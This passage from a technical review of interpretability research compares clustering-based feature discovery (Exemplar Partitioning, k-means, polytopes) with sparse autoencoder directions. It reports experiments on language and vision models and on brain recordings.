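Rumbelow acknowledges that Exemplar Partitioning, which assigns each activation to its nearest exemplar, has the same problem with combined features, and demonstrates it on Gemma 2 2B. Each of the 300 prompts consisted of a number, a colour in brackets and a second colour, such as "40 (blue) red", with 50 prompts for each ordered pair of different colours from red, blue and yellow. The program clustered the activations at the final token, where the second colour is the most prominent feature and the bracketed one is in the background.

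The table uses the adjusted Rand index to compare the regions with two correct groupings, one by final colour and one by colour pair. The index is 1 for exact agreement and averages 0 for random groupings. A smaller p means a smaller radius and more regions.

| p | Regions | Agreement with final colour | Agreement with colour pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 22 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
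| 18 | 7 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 29 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The program found the final colours with three regions and separated the colour pairs with more, but no setting produced one region for each background colour. In a second version, yellow appeared only in brackets. The program went from two regions, one for each final colour, to four, one for each pair. Yellow split both original regions, but no region corresponded to yellow alone.

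Someone who didn't know the answer would also have trouble choosing p. Agreement with the colour pairs was near-perfect only in a narrow range of p, and by 29 regions the program had split the pairs further, perhaps by number. The true groups in a real dataset are unknown, so a researcher wouldn't know to stop at seven regions.

The distances contain information that the assignments discard. With three regions, the nearest always matched the final colour, the second nearest matched the background colour, and the farthest matched the absent colour, so a researcher could read both colours from the order. This works neatly because there are only three colours and little else varies. In ordinary text, the second-nearest region might reflect the topic, the language or a similar word.

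Descriptions of regions can leave out weak features even when the regions separate them. Rumbelow gives the example of a grammatical role that always occurs with a more heavily weighted feature for the word itself. A fine partition might have a separate region for each role of the word, but a description based on what a region's members share would probably only name the word. Comparing a region with its neighbours might reveal the role, but Rumbelow leaves this for future work.

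Rumbelow's classifiers for properties such as topic and sentiment suggest that single regions often don't match the features people care about. Classifiers that used only the share of tokens in one region were right 64.1% of the time, and those that used only the average activation of one unit were right 65.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 70.8% with five regions and 78.0% with five units. Increasing the number of regions from 203 to 5,129 raised single-region accuracy only to 66.1%.

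### Whether the network uses the difference

Even if a cluster contains exactly the inputs with a certain feature, the network may not use the difference between those inputs and others. Rumbelow studied this with harmful and harmless requests, using the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the layer that separated them best, regions with no harmless requests contained 99% of the harmful requests in Gemma and all of them in Llama. Clustering the requests by their words alone put only 27% of the harmful ones in clusters with no harmless requests, so vocabulary doesn't explain most of the separation.

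The separation didn't reliably determine what the models did. Between them, the models complied with 112 harmful requests in the dataset, and 107 of these were in purely harmful regions. In another test, edits based on the regions changed about 90% of answers at layer 14 of each model, but only 22% in Gemma and 16% in Llama at the layers with the clearest separation. Edits along random directions at layer 14 changed none, which suggests that the models use something the regions capture there. But how well a layer separates two kinds of input is a poor guide to how much editing that layer will affect the answer.

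Editing one fact at a time is a stricter test, because the edit has to isolate a feature from everything that accompanies it. Rumbelow tried this on RAVEL, the benchmark of facts about places that Shafran and colleagues used. On a scale from 0 to 1, the regions scored at most 0.06 for changing the chosen fact and about 0.5 for leaving the others alone. Regions that combine features would explain these scores, since a region's direction contains everything its members share. However, the dictionary had only 203 regions, so the low scores may partly be due to its coarseness.

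### When a region has one meaning and a direction doesn't

A direction can also mix inputs that clusters keep apart. Suppose a layer represents temperature on a line, with cold at −1, lukewarm at 0 and hot at 1. No cut-off on this direction picks out the lukewarm inputs alone, because any cut-off that includes 0 also includes either −1 or 1. Three clusters would separate the three temperatures. Some features may also need more than one direction. Rumbelow cites work on language models by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who argue that not all features are one-dimensional.

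The polytope view gives a more general reason to study regions. For any activation vector, each ReLU unit in the later layers is either on or off. The boundaries between on and off divide activation space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within one polytope, the rest of the network computes a fixed set of weighted sums plus constants. Two polytopes that share a side differ only in whether one unit is on, so the network usually transforms nearby activations similarly.

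This isn't always true of activations that point in the same direction. For example, a later unit that computes ReLU(x + y − 3) outputs 0 for the vector (1, 1) and 1 for (2, 2). Supporters of the polytope view therefore argue that a direction may have different meanings at different strengths, while a small enough region has only one meaning.

They tested this by clustering activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 with HDBSCAN. Most clusters seemed to have a single meaning, such as a kind of animal, strings of DNA code or an emotional state. They also found that, relative to distance, more polytope boundaries separated activations for different classes of image than activations for the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, and more robust in later layers.

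Neither result shows that directions are inadequate. We would expect clusters with one meaning if the network represents similar inputs by similar vectors, whether or not its features are directions. In the same experiments, directions found by NMF also mostly had one meaning. A more direct test would be to check whether different ranges of activation along a single polysemantic direction have different meanings. La Rosa and colleagues did something similar for units and found some that responded to different concepts in different ranges.

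Many language models also rescale each vector to a standard length before passing it to a layer. This removes most of the difference between a vector and a longer one in the same direction, which weakens the argument from strength. Regions remain relevant, though, because the later units still divide the rescaled vectors into polytopes.

Supporters of the view also have doubts about clustering, because assigning an activation to one cluster treats it as having only one active feature. A region's single meaning may be a combination, such as "red French noun", that clustering can't break into parts. If each combination affected the later units in its own way, it might deserve to count as a separate feature, but supporters expect these effects to have a structure that a list of clusters would miss. They suggest looking for directions in the patterns of which later units are on and off, though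 they don't yet know how to handle interactions between these directions.

### Directions from clusters compared with single units

A cluster can also define a direction, which points towards its centroid. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tested whether such directions are easier to interpret than single units. They used a 256-channel early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

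1. Average each channel over all locations, which gives one activation vector per image.
2. Run k-means on the vectors and treat each centroid as a direction.
3. Find the five images that score highest along each direction, and the five that most activate each unit.
4. Measure how alike each set of five looks, using a separate image network to compare them.

The top images for the k-means directions were more alike than those for single units or for directions from PCA, ICA or NMF. On an arbitrary scale where higher is better, the k-means directions averaged −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best of several small SAEs. Using 128, 256 or 512 clusters made little difference.

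Klindt and colleagues also automated the task in which people choose between two photographs. A program chose whichever image was more similar to one of nine top images. It predicted responses along the k-means directions better than it predicted the responses of single units, even when the images came from the middle of the activation range. The improvement was largest when the program compared colours and smallest when it compared class labels. The program is only a rough substitute for people, since its agreement with human choices reached at most 0.71 (0.5 is chance) in early layers.

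Klindt and colleagues also found that k-means directions were more interpretable than single units in an untrained network, so this advantage alone doesn't show that the trained network had learned distributed features. Similar images produce similar activations even in a random network, so averaging a group of those activations can give a direction whose top images look alike. Training did change what the directions and units responded to, which is better evidence of learning than the advantage over single units. Colour predicted their responses best before training, and class labels did so afterwards.

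Another of their tests used pairs of units instead of clusters. They rescaled the units' activations, added them for every pair, and compared the sum's top images with those of the more interpretable unit in the pair. Most sums were harder to interpret, but a good fraction were easier, as we would expect if some features are spread over two units. With 32,640 possible pairs, though, some would look better by chance, so the best pairs need checking on new images.

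Klindt and colleagues then applied the same method to three sets of brain recordings:

- responses from 449 sites in the visual cortex of macaques to 1,379 images of faces and objects;
- responses from 159 neurons in a macaque face area to 2,100 images of human and monkey faces;
- brain scans of eight people, each of whom saw at least 9,000 photographs.

The program again predicted responses along the k-means directions better than it predicted those of single neurons, recording sites or voxels (the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures). In the first set, some clusters had clear themes, such as faces, keyboard keys or round objects. In the scans, the directions also matched better across people and sessions than voxels did.

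The brain results show that the method's advantage extends beyond artificial networks, but nobody has tested whether the brain uses the directions by changing the activity along them. The better match between people and sessions may also come partly from averaging, because a direction that combines many voxels has less measurement noise than one voxel. A cluster can also be rebuilt for a second person by averaging that person's responses to the same images, which helps to align the two. Comparing the k-means directions with random combinations of equally many voxels would show how much of the improvement came from reducing noise.

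### Clusters compared with SAE directions

k-means and SAEs are more closely related than they may seem. Budd and colleagues show that k-means is equivalent to a restricted autoencoder that represents each activation by one centroid at a fixed strength. An SAE relaxes this by letting strengths vary and several directions combine. An SAE with very few directions can also behave much like a clustering method. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses SAEs with between 5 and 50 directions to sort the sentences that models write while reasoning, and describes this as effectively a form of clustering.

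According to Budd and colleagues, the most accurate method of this general type combines clusters with separate directions of variation inside each one, as mixtures of factor analyzers do. In a small test with 100 points in three clusters, an SAE had a lower error than k-means but a higher error than k-means with one added direction per cluster. The disadvantage of separate directions is that the first direction in one cluster is unrelated to the first direction in another. An SAE gives up some accuracy to use the same directions in every region.

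Reconstruction accuracy is weak evidence of which method describes a network better. In the informal test on Pythia-70M, k-means captured about as much of the variance as basic SAEs, while better SAEs often exceeded 90%. A quick check on GPT-2 gave about 87% for k-means with 3,072 clusters and 95% for an SAE with 32 active directions. k-means represented each activation with only a cluster number, while the SAE used 32 directions and their strengths. The researcher who ran the Pythia test also tentatively found that k-means did almost as well on random numbers, and regards the test as evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

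It is more informative to test whether the two methods find the same features. Rumbelow compared Exemplar Partitioning with an SAE of 16,384 directions on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each region and each SAE direction, the program listed the highest-scoring tokens in a sample of text, up to 100. The overlap between two lists is twice the number of shared tokens divided by the total length of both, so two lists of 100 with 50 tokens in common have an overlap of 0.5. The following results use the mean of each region to represent it.

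| Regions | Average overlap with best SAE match | Regions with a match above 0.5 | SAE directions with a match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203 | 0.34 | 20% | 0.3% |
| 1,193 | 0.31 | 13% | 1.1% |
| 5,129 | 0.30 | 12% | 3.3% |
| 20,295 | 0.30 | 11% | 6.7% |

Most regions therefore had no close match in the SAE, and even the largest dictionary matched few of the SAE's directions. Rumbelow warns that low overlap doesn't prove that either method missed a concept. Suppose a region and an SAE direction both detect a word that occurs 5,000 times in the sample. If each ranks the occurrences differently for incidental reasons, their lists of 100 will share only about two tokens, for an overlap of 0.02. If the word occurs only 100 times, the lists will be identical. The test favours rare features, so comparing all the tokens that activate each detector would be fairer.

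Agreement was much higher in a comparison on whole texts. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They used an OpenAI model to turn each post into a vector representing its meaning, then trained an SAE with 128 directions on these vectors, allowing four directions to be active for each post. To check their choice of method, they also ran k-means with 128 clusters and PCA with 64 components, counting the two ends of each component as separate features.

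To match the features, they scored how strongly each one applied to every post and compared the scores. For k-means, the score was the negative squared distance from the post to the cluster's centroid, so each post had a score for every cluster, not just its own. Two features counted as similar if their scores agreed more closely than they would after random shuffling.

| Compared with the SAE | One-to-one matches | SAE features split or merged | Other method's features split or merged | Only in the SAE | Only in the other method |
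|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 83 | 39 | 35 | 6 | 10 |
| PCA | 76 | 42 | 44 | 10 | 8 |

About two thirds of the SAE's features had a one-to-one match among the clusters, and only six had no counterpart. Important topics, such as using ChatGPT for therapy, appeared with all three methods. But PCA did almost as well as k-means, so the agreement doesn't show that these features form separate clusters. It may mean that a forum has some prominent topics that almost any method would find.

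The standard for a match was also low. Shuffling destroys any relationship between two features, and with so many posts, even a weak relationship could exceed the chance level that remains. When several features on each side were connected, Dai and colleagues used an algorithm to pick the best pairs, so some of the 83 matches may be the closest pairs available rather than two versions of the same feature. These vectors also summarise whole posts, and 128 features are enough only for fairly broad topics. The result may not apply to the activations inside a language model, where Exemplar Partitioning and the SAE agreed much less.

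*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) compares SAE directions with clusters of tokens in Pythia-70M, grouped by their susceptibilities rather than their activations. Susceptibilities measure how parts of the model respond to small changes in the data. For each cluster, the paper took up to 30 examples and looked for SAE directions that were active in at least 80% of them. It found 259 such directions. Most were active in less than 5% of examples from random clusters, so they weren't just active everywhere.

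This test still can't distinguish a cluster that matches a feature from one that covers only part of it. Suppose an SAE direction for French is active on 4% of tokens, and a cluster of French colour words contains 1% of tokens. The direction is active throughout the cluster and rarely active elsewhere, so it passes, although three quarters of the tokens it is active on are outside the cluster. Measuring the share of the direction's active tokens that fall inside the cluster would distinguish the two cases.
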